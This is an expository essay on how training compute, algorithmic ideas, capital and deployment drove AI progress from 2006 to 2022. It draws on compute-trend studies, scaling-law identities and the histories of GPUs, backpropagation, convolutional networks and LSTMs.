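# Compute, architecture, capital and deployment as separate drivers of AI progress, 2006 to 2022, and how their timing differs

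## What the drivers are and what it means to say when one moved

Accounts of artificial intelligence (AI) progress between 2006 and 2022 usually credit some mixture of more computation, better methods, higher company spending and wider use of the results. These four drivers can advance at different times, and some cause others, although writers often treat them as a single trend. Any claim about which one mattered or came first therefore depends on exactly how the writer defines and dates each one.

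In 2006 AI meant mostly narrow statistical programs that filtered spam, ranked search results, read handwritten digits and produced rough translations. No program could reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph. By the end of 2022 anyone with a browser could ask ChatGPT, a chatbot from the company OpenAI, for an essay or a short computer program. Chatbots' answers were fluent but often false. People could also get a picture from DALL-E 2 or Midjourney by describing it. The laboratory DeepMind had built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of proteins accurately enough to surprise structural biologists.

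### Training, and how to count it

The famous systems of 2022 were neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". Training is the search for good values of the parameters. The computer runs the formula on an example and measures how far the output is from the right answer, an error called the loss. It then works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, makes those changes and moves on to the next example. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Large models go through several rounds of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), pre-training on a large amount of general data often needs the most computing,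 and fine-tuning on selected data and feedback comes after it. Running the finished network for a user is called inference.

Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The legal definition in Article 3 of the EU's AI Act covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" on such numbers. FLOP is a count, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. People often confuse the two. For example, a footnote in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, spells out FLOP as operations per second, but the model uses it as a count.

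A simple rule gives the total for a training run. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to run the network and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text therefore needs about $6 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 10^{10} = 1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

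Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed tests with a score. The best-known benchmark for vision is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in 2012, scores 79.1% on ImageNet in the version trained for *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), if an answer counts as right when the correct label is among the top five guesses. Scores like this are an awkward measure of progress over time. Hernandez and Brown point out that a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is a much greater achievement than one from 89% to 94%. Accuracy on photographs also isn't measured in the same units as translation quality. Hernandez and Brown therefore held the score fixed and measured how much compute it takes to reach that score.

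A scaling law describes the whole curve instead of one point on it. It is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives a model's error from its size, data and compute. Ho and colleagues start from this one:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Returns diminish steeply. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would only halve the middle term, and would not change the last term, which depends only on data.

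### Four drivers, and a fifth that the list leaves out

Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model once. Training an unchanged design on twice as many chips for the same number of weeks, with the chips equally busy, doubles it. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, lists three sources of its growth: more chips in parallel, longer runs and better chips. Giving a chess program more time per move may also improve its play, but that extra arithmetic is inference and doesn't count as training compute.

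An algorithmic idea is any change in method that improves a model at a given amount of compute and data. Architecture, the design of the network itself, is one kind of algorithmic idea, though the word is often wrongly used for all of them. While preparing their measurements, Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the corrections to the parameters during training. Measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold with no change to the networks, so the gain came from an algorithmic idea other than architecture. Better low-level code that keeps the chips busier is not an algorithmic idea, because it saves time and money without changing the number of FLOP. Hernandez and Brown leave such gains out of their count.

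"Capital" can mean either training capital or broad AI investment. Training capital is the money spent on the chips, energy and staff behind a model, including a laboratory's bill for renting chips. Broad AI investment covers all equity deals, mergers and public offerings of firms classed as AI firms. It includes a larger firm's purchase of an AI start-up, which training capital excludes because a change of owner may not fund any computation. Figures for broad investment are much easier to find, so they often appear in arguments that are really about training capital.

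Deployment means putting a model into a product or service that people use. The release of ChatGPT was a deployment, while AlphaGo's public matches against champions were demonstrations. The AI Act draws a similar line by excluding from its definition of a general-purpose model any model that developers use only for research or prototyping before it reaches the market. The Act uses "deployer" in a different sense, to mean the organisation that uses a system, which may have had no part in building or releasing it. Adoption, the share of firms or people who use AI, is a separate quantity. Adoption of earlier technologies was slow. Hernandez and Brown note that about 30 years passed between the start of the information-technology era and the point when more than half of American homes had a personal computer.

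Researchers in the field would find this list of drivers odd because it omits data. Hernandez and Brown name algorithms, data and compute as the factors behind progress. So do Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The scaling law shows why data belongs among these factors, since its data term remains however one changes the network.

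The list of four drivers can omit data because data is already counted in two of them. The quantity of data counts towards compute, since $C \approx 6ND$ means that training a model of the same size on twice the text takes twice the FLOP. Its quality counts towards algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data among the efficiency gains often called algorithmic progress, and Ho and colleagues mention using textbook-quality examples and pruning poor ones as ways to train on much smaller datasets. If cleaning web text halves the compute a model needs, the saving is usually counted as algorithmic progress. Sevilla and colleagues leave data to later work. Tom Davidson says he models software and compute but not data in his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, on how fast AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. Estimates for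 the other drivers will include some of data's contribution.

### Two identities

Most attempts to compare the drivers rest on two multiplications. The first joins compute to algorithms:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, relative to a reference year. If a 2018 method matches a 2012 method's score with a twenty-fifth of the compute, efficiency has risen 25-fold. A compute-equivalent gain describes the same improvement as the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the benefit of the new method.

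Hernandez and Brown took an earlier OpenAI estimate that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, multiplied it by their own 25-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet, and got 7.5 million. The product is an estimate of how much more compute researchers would have needed to match the systems of 2018 if they had found no better methods after 2012 and had simply scaled up compute, parameters and data, with a little tuning. Hernandez and Brown call the figure speculative, and both factors are open to doubt. The 25-fold gain comes from one vision task. The 300,000-fold estimate is based on few systems, and Sevilla and colleagues, with a much larger dataset, found more moderate growth.

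Ho and colleagues give the identity a firmer mathematical form. They let progress inflate both the parameters and the data at a steady rate after a reference year $Y_0$, so that a model from year $Y$ behaves as if it had

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y - Y_0)}.$$

The rates $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ describe how fast methods improve in their use of parameters and of data. Put these into the rule for compute and the exponentials come out in front:

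$$C_{\text{eff}} \approx 6 N_{\text{eff}} D_{\text{eff}} = C \times e^{(\alpha' + \beta')(Y - Y_0)}$$

The last factor is algorithmic efficiency. In this form it depends only on the date, which makes the strong assumption that a given method multiplies efficiency by the same amount for a tiny model as for an enormous one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that contradict this: some innovations help more at larger scale, and the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which older algorithm is used as the reference. The factors can still be multiplied together at a stated scale and against a stated reference, so a claim like "algorithms improved tenfold" needs to specify both.

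The second identity joins compute to money:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{money spent on it} \times \text{FLOP per dollar}$$

FLOP per dollar, or price-performance, is the computing power that one dollar of hardware buys. It's easy to confuse with algorithmic efficiency because improving either makes a given result cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats them as separate reasons why training costs fall: a dollar buys more operations, and a given result needs fewer of them.

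*GATE* illustrates price-performance with the Nvidia H100, an AI chip that costs about \$30,000 and performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. That is $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in a year, or $10^{18}$ FLOP per dollar per year. At that rate, the small language model above, with its $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, would use about \$120 worth of chip if the owner wrote the chip off in one year and ran it at full speed throughout. Nobody manages full speed, and a big run also needs cooling, power, fast links between chips, and engineers. The identity holds only if the price includes everything the money has to cover.

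Capital and compute therefore overlap, because compute grows partly through higher spending. If a company spends ten times as much on a training run and prices don't change, compute also rises tenfold, and listing the two increases as separate contributions counts one event twice. The rest of the growth in compute comes from better price-performance. Epoch AI's current rates allow a rough split, although they postdate most of the period. Compute for training frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and training costs about 3.5-fold, which leaves a factor of about 1.4 a year for cheaper compute. In Epoch AI's separate series for chips, performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The two figures are close, though their dates don't match exactly, and by either one, bigger budgets contributed more to compute growth than better prices did.

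Money does not automatically turn into compute. Hernandez and Brown observe that, in a fixed time, a researcher is limited by how many chips are available, which is mainly a question of finance, and by how many can usefully work on one problem at once, which is a question of science. Supply is also a constraint. *GATE* models costs as rising faster than the amount bought when everyone expands together, and cites a figure of 1.6 to 2.2 years for a chip factory to go from construction to production. Spending can therefore increase well before the compute it pays for becomes available. Capital also pays the researchers who find algorithmic ideas, and Hernandez and Brown think it likely that rising investment helped to keep algorithmic progress going.

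Davidson combines the two identities into one product, software × FLOP per dollar × dollars, so the factors' growth rates add. According to Epoch AI's summary, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of transformative AI used the same three factors. These factors take effect at different speeds. In *GATE*, a better algorithm raises the value of every chip already installed, whereas a better chip helps only those who buy it.

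Deployment appears in neither identity. A trained model is the same list of numbers whether it has ten users or ten million, so use does not improve it. Use can improve later models, but only indirectly. Revenue, or the hope of it, funds the next training run, users' text and clicks become data, and developers learn what to fix from complaints and ratings. *GATE* models the revenue route, with part of the extra output from automation reinvested in AI. Deployment also competes with training for compute, because every query needs inference, which draws on the same stock.

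### Three kinds of date

At least three dates can mark when a driver moved. First appearance is the date of the earliest public instance, such as a paper or a product launch. It is usually easy to find but is often a poor guide to the driver's effects, because most new methods go unused for years. A trend break is the date when a data series starts to grow at a clearly different rate. Arrival at large scale is the date when something becomes big or common enough to pass a threshold, which the analyst has to choose.

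Trend breaks depend partly on judgment, although they look the most objective of the three. Sevilla and colleagues find that training compute began growing faster around 2010, but they saw no visible jump there, and their results barely change if the new era starts in 2012. They also describe a separate group of very large models that begins with AlphaGo in late 2015. They picked the members of that group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. When they looked only at record-setting models, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015. The large models existed, but whether late 2015 counts as a trend break depends on which models are included in the series.

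The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has all three kinds of date. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, and it soon matched an older translation system using about a sixtieth of the training compute. Its trend break is harder to date. Earlier work by Sevilla and colleagues found that the parameter counts of language models began to grow much faster somewhere between 2016 and 2018. The transformer may well be part of the reason, but that range starts before 2017. It arrived at large scale in training by 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that took about 1.5 times the compute of the largest system of 2017, and in daily life in late 2022, when chat products built on transformers reached a mass market. So "the transformer arrived" can mean 2017, 2020 or 2022, and someone who says that architecture ran five years ahead of deployment is comparing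 the first appearance of the architecture with the large-scale arrival of deployment.

Sometimes the choice of date reverses the order. The convolutional network, an architecture for images, had an early success on handwritten digits in 1989, in work that Ho and colleagues cite. If that date is used, architecture led the upturn in training compute, which came around 2010, by two decades. If the convolutional network is dated to 2012, when AlexNet made it famous, compute led by two years, or the two moved together if the upturn is also dated to 2012.

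## Computing power used for training

By the end of 2010, one gaming graphics card could do the arithmetic needed to train most of the notable neural networks of the day in less than 24 hours, but few researchers used anything like that capacity. Once they did, training compute grew much faster than chips improved. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimate that it grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018. They note that it would have grown only sevenfold if it had doubled every two years, which is roughly the rate at which Moore's law says the number of transistors on a chip increases.

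### Graphics chips and their first use in training

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip made for games that works out the colours of millions of pixels at the same time. It has many simple arithmetic units working side by side, while an ordinary processor has a few fast ones. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be split into many small multiplications that don't depend on each other, so GPUs suit it well.

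Programming a GPU for anything except graphics used to be awkward because the programmer had to express the calculation as a drawing task. Nvidia, a leading GPU maker, removed most of that difficulty with CUDA, which let programmers write general-purpose GPU programs in a version of C. The company announced CUDA in November 2006 and released it in 2007.

Sevilla and colleagues trace the case for training large models on GPUs to a 2005 paper. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard trained convolutional networks on a GPU and reported that it ran three to four times as fast as a CPU. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported speed-ups of up to 70 times, on models with as many as 100 million parameters. In 2011 Dan Ciresan and colleagues at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA reported speed-ups of 10 to 60 times for convolutional networks. Each team timed its GPU program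 against a different CPU program, so these ratios don't measure how much GPUs improved between 2006 and 2011.

Ciresan's networks, which had up to nine hidden layers (layers of calculation between the input and the output), also improved substantially on earlier scores for handwritten digits. According to Sevilla and colleagues, researchers commonly used GPUs to train large models by 2010. Amodei and Hernandez call GPU use in machine learning uncommon before 2012. These descriptions can both be right, since few researchers trained large models. By either account, GPU training became common three to five years after CUDA came out.

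Meanwhile, chips became faster. The GTX 580, a gaming card from late 2010, had a top speed of about $1.58 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second, and the K80, a data-centre board from 2014, reached $8.5 \times 10^{12}$. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 added circuits that multiply small matrices in a lower-precision format, which neural networks tolerate well. Google designed its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and had it running in its data centres by 2015, but this first version could only run networks that had already been trained. The version announced in 2017 could also train them, so 2017 is the better date for the TPU as a source of training compute.

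By a rough calculation, training runs in 2010 and 2011 used much less computing power than was available. At a third of its top speed, a GTX 580 graphics card performs about $4.5 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP in a day. Epoch AI's table of notable models has ten entries for those two years, ranging from $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ to $5.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. The smallest would have taken the card about 11 minutes and the largest about 29 hours. These figures cover only the final training run, and researchers usually make many trial runs first, so the real gap was smaller. Even so, ten such cards running for a month could have performed about 250 times as many operations as the largest entry required. To use them this way, a laboratory would have needed to train one network across all ten cards, which few people knew how to do.

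In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI calls this situation a compute overhang and suggests it lasted from 2010 to about 2018. On this account, developers discovered that deep learning improved with scale and rapidly took up computing power that already existed. Growth slowed beyond roughly $10^{22}$ FLOP because they then needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. The ten early entries fit it well but can't show why researchers held back.

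### Estimating the compute behind a finished network

Papers often omit training compute, so analysts estimate it. They can count the operations the network performs on one example and multiply by the number of examples. Or they can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and utilisation, which is the fraction of top speed the chips reach.

Amodei and Hernandez estimated the training compute both ways for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that the Chinese company Baidu presented in 2015. Training went through 12,000 hours of recordings 20 times, at 50 steps per second of sound, for a total of $4.3 \times 10^{10}$ steps. Each step needed about 98 million multiply-and-add pairs. Each pair is two operations, and calculating the corrections triples the total, so a step took about $5.9 \times 10^8$ FLOP and the whole run $2.5 \times 10^{19}$. The hardware estimate, based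 on 16 GPUs running for five days at an assumed half of their top speed of $6 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second, is $2.1 \times 10^{19}$. The two estimates are close, although the hardware figure depends heavily on the assumed utilisation.

When they lacked better information, Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed that GPUs reached 33% of their top speed. Sevilla and colleagues often assumed 10%. The compute estimate for the same run could therefore be about three times larger in Amodei and Hernandez's dataset. An error of that size barely affects a trend in which compute grows millions of times over, as long as the error stays about the same from year to year.

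### The trends in 123 systems

Sevilla and colleagues compiled data on 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. A system qualified if its paper involved learning, reported experiments and advanced the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example through more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in a well-known product. The team chose papers from 2020 onwards by judgement because there had been little time for others to cite them. It left out a handful of systems with unusually low compute, often from new fields such as poker and hide-and-seek, and counted only the compute used in each system's final training run.

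They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

$$\log_{10} C = a + b\,t$$

Here $t$ is the publication date in years and $b$ is the growth rate in factors of ten per year. A straight line on this scale means compute grows by the same factor every year. The doubling time in months is $12 \log_{10} 2 / b$, or about $3.6/b$. To test how much the result depended on particular systems, they resampled the data 1,000 times, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two. The ranges below cover the middle 95% of the results. The last column converts the doubling times into yearly growth.

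| Systems | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% range (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5-fold |
| Regular-scale, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3-fold |
| Large-scale, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3-fold |

The early trend roughly matches Moore's law, as if researchers had moved to better computers when they became available without using many more of them for each experiment. The estimate is based on about one system every three years, and the paper's conclusion gives a doubling time of 18 months instead of 21.3. This discrepancy doesn't change the finding that growth later accelerated, because the ranges for the two periods are far apart.

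The fitted trends are less useful for dating the start of the new era. Moving it from 2010 to 2012 changes the doubling time for all systems together only from 5.6 to 5.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 for historical reasons. GPU training and competitive deep networks both existed by then, and speech-recognition researchers were gradually accepting deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. These reasons are reasonable, but they rest on the history of the field rather than on a measured break in the compute data.

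The hand-picked large-scale group is even more doubtful. The team fitted a cut-off to the systems it had chosen, at 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of systems published within two years of each other. Lowering the cut-off to 0.54 enlarges the group from 20 systems to 32 and changes its doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The slower growth therefore doesn't depend much on the cut-off, but that can't show that the group is a separate kind of system. The group's beginning also looks less abrupt in Epoch AI's current table, which lists SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014, at $3.0 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, not far below the $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ of the first AlphaGo ten months later.

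In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI dropped the cut-off and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. By this definition, the clearest change after 2010 is a slowdown around 2018, to about 4.2-fold growth a year, though it could plausibly have begun any time from October 2016 to August 2019. The "compute take-off" came later for language models than for the field as a whole. Their training compute started from a low base and grew more than ninefold a year after mid-2017. Growth then slowed around mid-2020, when the largest language models had caught up with the largest systems of any kind.

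Sevilla and colleagues suggest several reasons why the largest systems might have grown more slowly. One is the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when some GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price. The shortage came too late to explain a break in 2018, but it could have held growth down afterwards. It also left some researchers wanting more computing power than they could get, the reverse of the situation in 2010. Other possible reasons are that splitting a huge model across many chips took specialist engineers and that training budgets were limited. Some companies may also have kept their largest models secret, in which case part of the slowdown isn't real.

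### Why earlier counts found 3.4 months and more than two years

Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months, much shorter than 5.7 months, using about 15 systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, at the end of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues got 3.7 months from the 31 systems in their own data for those years, so the choice of years explains most of the disagreement. Excluding the large-scale systems lengthens the doubling time to 4.5 months.

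The fit for the years after December 2017 gives a doubling time of 4.5 months for all systems together. Compute thus appears to grow faster in each half of the period than in the whole, where the doubling time is 5.7 months. This is possible because the first fitted line ends near $10^{21}$ FLOP and the second starts near $5 \times 10^{19}$, about twenty times lower. Either the sample contains unusually large systems just before the dividing date or unusually small ones just after it. A series that ends or starts at that date will therefore show rapid growth regardless of the underlying trend.

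In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov looked only at the largest experiments and reached the opposite conclusion. Lyzhov added seven newer systems to the OpenAI chart and found that compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the old trend would have required an experiment with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which would probably have cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Sevilla and colleagues summarise this as a doubling time of more than two years.

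Sevilla and colleagues think the studies by Lyzhov and by Amodei and Hernandez both went wrong by assuming a single trend. In their view, a few companies with much bigger budgets started a new trend in late 2015, at a higher level of training compute. Amodei and Hernandez mixed the jump to that level with ordinary growth, while Lyzhov measured growth starting from the higher level.

A simpler explanation for much of the stall may be that estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute disagree. The 300,000-fold rise ends with this model, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned only from games against itself, and the apparent stall is measured from it. Multiplying AlexNet's roughly $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP by 300,000 gives $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI's table now lists $6.5 \times 10^{20}$, about 200 times less. The gap is too large for ordinary estimation error, since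 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes even its most speculative figures as accurate within a factor of 30. The two figures may count different work. Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games to produce training data, according to Epoch AI, and a total that excluded those simulations would be far smaller.

With the lower figure, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, compared with 1.5 times under the older estimates. Other systems still show rapid growth in the early years. In the same table, Google's translation system of September 2016 used $6.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, 14,000 times AlexNet's total four years earlier, which implies a doubling every 3.5 months. From that system to GPT-3 in May 2020, compute doubled about every eight months. From GPT-3 to Google's language model PaLM in April 2022, it rose eightfold, doubling about every seven months.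 Comparisons between pairs of systems are crude, but these suggest that growth slowed after 2016 and provide no evidence that it stopped.

The measured total growth also depends on which systems are compared. Sevilla and colleagues announced in 2022 that training compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, which requires a small system as the starting point. The largest 2010 entry in the current table is a language model with $5.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, and PaLM used about 46 million times as much. That increase still implies a doubling every 5.4 months, close to the fitted trend.

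### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run's compute is the product of four quantities:

$$C = \text{number of chips} \times \text{top speed per chip} \times \text{time} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Epoch AI estimated that, among 63 frontier models published from 2018 onwards, the number of chips used for training grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and chip speed 1.41-fold (all median estimates). Chip utilisation seemed to rise by about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had usable figures, so Epoch AI left it out of its main breakdown of compute growth.

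The medians multiply to

$$1.69 \times 1.53 \times 1.41 \approx 3.65,$$

which is less than the 4.17-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured directly. The shortfall arises because many models lack one or more of the figures, so each median comes from a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI multiplied the three quantities for each model with complete records and fitted a trend to the result, it got 4.27-fold a year, which agrees well with the direct measurement.

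Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated from logarithms. Using the three medians, the number of chips accounts for about 41% of the growth, longer training for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Most of the growth since 2018 therefore came from using more chips for longer. Part of the gain in chip speed came from researchers switching to shorter number formats, which run faster, because Epoch AI counted the speed for the format each model used. The split is fairly stable but varies with the sample. The number of chips accounts for 48% among only the five largest models at any time, and starting in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6-fold a year.

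These figures don't cover 2010 to 2017, when training compute first began to grow faster than Moore's law. Two worked examples from Amodei and Hernandez illustrate the growth in that period. In 2013, an image network from New York University trained on one GPU for 12 days. Three years later, Google's Neural Architecture Search, a program that looks for good network designs, used 800 GPUs for 28 days. The number of chips rose 800-fold, the speed of each chip 2.7-fold and the training time 2.3-fold, which multiplies to an increase of about 5,000-fold. On the logarithmic measure, the number of chips accounts for 78% of the increase. This pair is extreme, because the search trained 12,800 separate networks and the GPUs seldom had to work together. Using 800 GPUs was also very unusual in 2016. According to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, cluster sizes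 had grown only about 20-fold by 2024.

Prices support the same reading for these years. According to *On AI and Compute*, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) found that the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest experiments. Compute in those experiments doubled every 3.5 months, so compute per dollar doubled every 14 to 42 months. Cheaper hardware helped, but most of the increase had to come from larger purchases or from chips that companies already owned. In 2018 most neural-network compute went into inference, so a large company could move chips from running old models to training new ones.

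Extra chips help only if they can work on the same problem. Usually, each chip processes its own share of the examples, and the chips then average their corrections before the next step. Adding chips puts more examples behind each correction, but past a certain point the additional examples hardly improve it. Amodei and Hernandez say that these diminishing returns limited the value of larger runs between 2014 and 2016, when the biggest results used 10 to 100 GPUs. They attribute the next jump partly to TPUs and faster links between chips, and partly to methods that made better use of parallel work, such as training with very large batches. Some of the growth in training compute therefore depended on algorithmic ideas, so money alone could not have bought it when the chips first went on sale.

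## Algorithmic ideas and architectures

Many of the AI methods that ran on graphics chips were older than the chips. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, dates from 1970, and the convolutional design dates from 1979. Other ideas spread within a year or two of publication, and one of them was nearly obsolete five years later.

### Three ideas that waited decades

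Backpropagation calculates how each parameter should change during training. It starts with the loss at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input, so one backward pass yields the corrections for the entire network. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, credits Seppo Linnainmaa with publishing it first, in 1970, and Paul Werbos with proposing it for neural networks in 1982. David Rumelhart and colleagues showed in the mid-1980s that it could produce useful features in the hidden layers.

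A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. It can therefore detect an edge anywhere after learning about edges once, and it needs far fewer parameters than a network with separate weights for each position. Kunihiko Fukushima published the basic design in 1979. In 1989, Yann LeCun's team successfully trained such a network by backpropagation to recognize handwritten digits.

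The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an architecture for sequences such as speech and text. It is a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and carries an internal state forward. During training, the corrections have to travel back through every step, and in an ordinary recurrent network each step multiplies them by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, only $0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$ of a correction is left after 100 steps. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in 1991, and he and Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. In the form that became standard around 2000, its memory $c$ changes at step $t$ by

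$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the new content, $i_t$ controls how much of it enters and $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory stays. When $f_t$ is close to 1, corrections pass back along the memory almost undiminished.

| Idea | First form | Large-scale payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 2010, deep networks trained on GPUs | 40 years |
| Convolutional network | 1979 | 2011 to 2012, image-recognition contests | 32 to 33 years |
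| LSTM | 1997 | 2015 to 2016, Google's speech recognition and translation | 18 to 19 years |

The gaps are shorter if measured from a later starting point. The second gap is 22 or 23 years if counted from the first convolutional network that LeCun's team trained, and banks were already using his networks to read cheques in the 1990s. Schmidhuber also has a stake in this history, as he acknowledges, because he helped to invent the LSTM and his laboratory built the convolutional networks that won contests in 2011. The publication dates are easy to check, but his claims that later, more famous methods are versions of earlier ones from his group are more open to dispute.

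Schmidhuber attributes much of the delay to hardware. He says compute had to become 1,000 times cheaper between his group's LSTM language experiments of 2001 and Google's translation system of 2016. His rule of thumb that compute becomes ten times cheaper every five years gives exactly this figure, so it is probably an extrapolation. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet, also cite a lack of data. In a prologue to the republished *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they write that the deep networks of the 1980s needed far more labelled examples and hugely more computation.

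Researchers also kept improving the ideas during the wait. The 1997 LSTM lacked the forget gate $f_t$, and the method that let LSTMs learn speech without someone marking where each sound begins came only in 2006. Cheaper chips alone would therefore not have closed the LSTM's gap, because part of it was due to unfinished research.

### Training deeper networks, 2006 to 2012

*Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, 2006) reports that deep neural networks generally did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often did worse. Bengio and colleagues suspected that training from random starting values got stuck near poor solutions.

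In theory, depth should have been a large advantage. One example is parity, which means deciding whether a string of $d$ bits contains an odd number of ones. The support vector machine was the leading rival to neural networks at the time, and its common Gaussian form needs on the order of $2^d$ parameters for this task. A network with one hidden layer needs on the order of $d^2$, and one with about $\log_2 d$ layers needs on the order of $d$. For 20 bits, ignoring constant factors, the three models need about a million, 400 and 20 parameters respectively.

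Layer-by-layer pretraining offered a way to avoid the bad starting values. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) trained the bottom layer alone to model the images, froze it, and passed the images through it to get a new description of each one. They trained the next layer on those descriptions, repeated the process for the layers above, and then adjusted all the layers together. The early layers needed no labels because they were first trained only to capture regularities in the data.

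The resulting network, with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights, misclassified 1.25% of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. The best backpropagation networks without special tailoring to the task misclassified 1.5%, or 25 more digits, and support vector machines misclassified 1.4%. The result mattered because it showed that a deep network could outperform these methods, and other groups soon reported successes with the same strategy. Schmidhuber objects that he had pretrained a stack of recurrent networks in 1991, for much the same reasons.

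In 2010 Dan Ciresan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory set a new MNIST record without pretraining of this kind. They trained a deep network by plain backpropagation on a GPU, using the older tanh unit and ordinary random starting values. At least for digits, then, a fast chip was enough to train a deep network well, which had seemed to require a new method.

Meanwhile, *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) examined why training from random starting values went wrong. It traced part of the trouble to the logistic sigmoid, the S-shaped function that many networks used to compute each unit's output. The sigmoid's average output is above zero, which could push the top hidden layer into the flat end of the S, where a change in the input barely changes the output and the corrections become tiny. Even at its steepest point the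 sigmoid has a slope of 1/4, so ten such layers shrink a correction by a factor of at least $4^{10}$, about a million, unless large weights compensate.

Their remedy was to choose the random starting weights so that signals keep roughly the same size on the way up and corrections keep roughly the same size on the way down. For a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, they set the variance of the weights to

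$$\operatorname{Var}(w) = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}.$$

Training converged substantially faster, with no change to the architecture.

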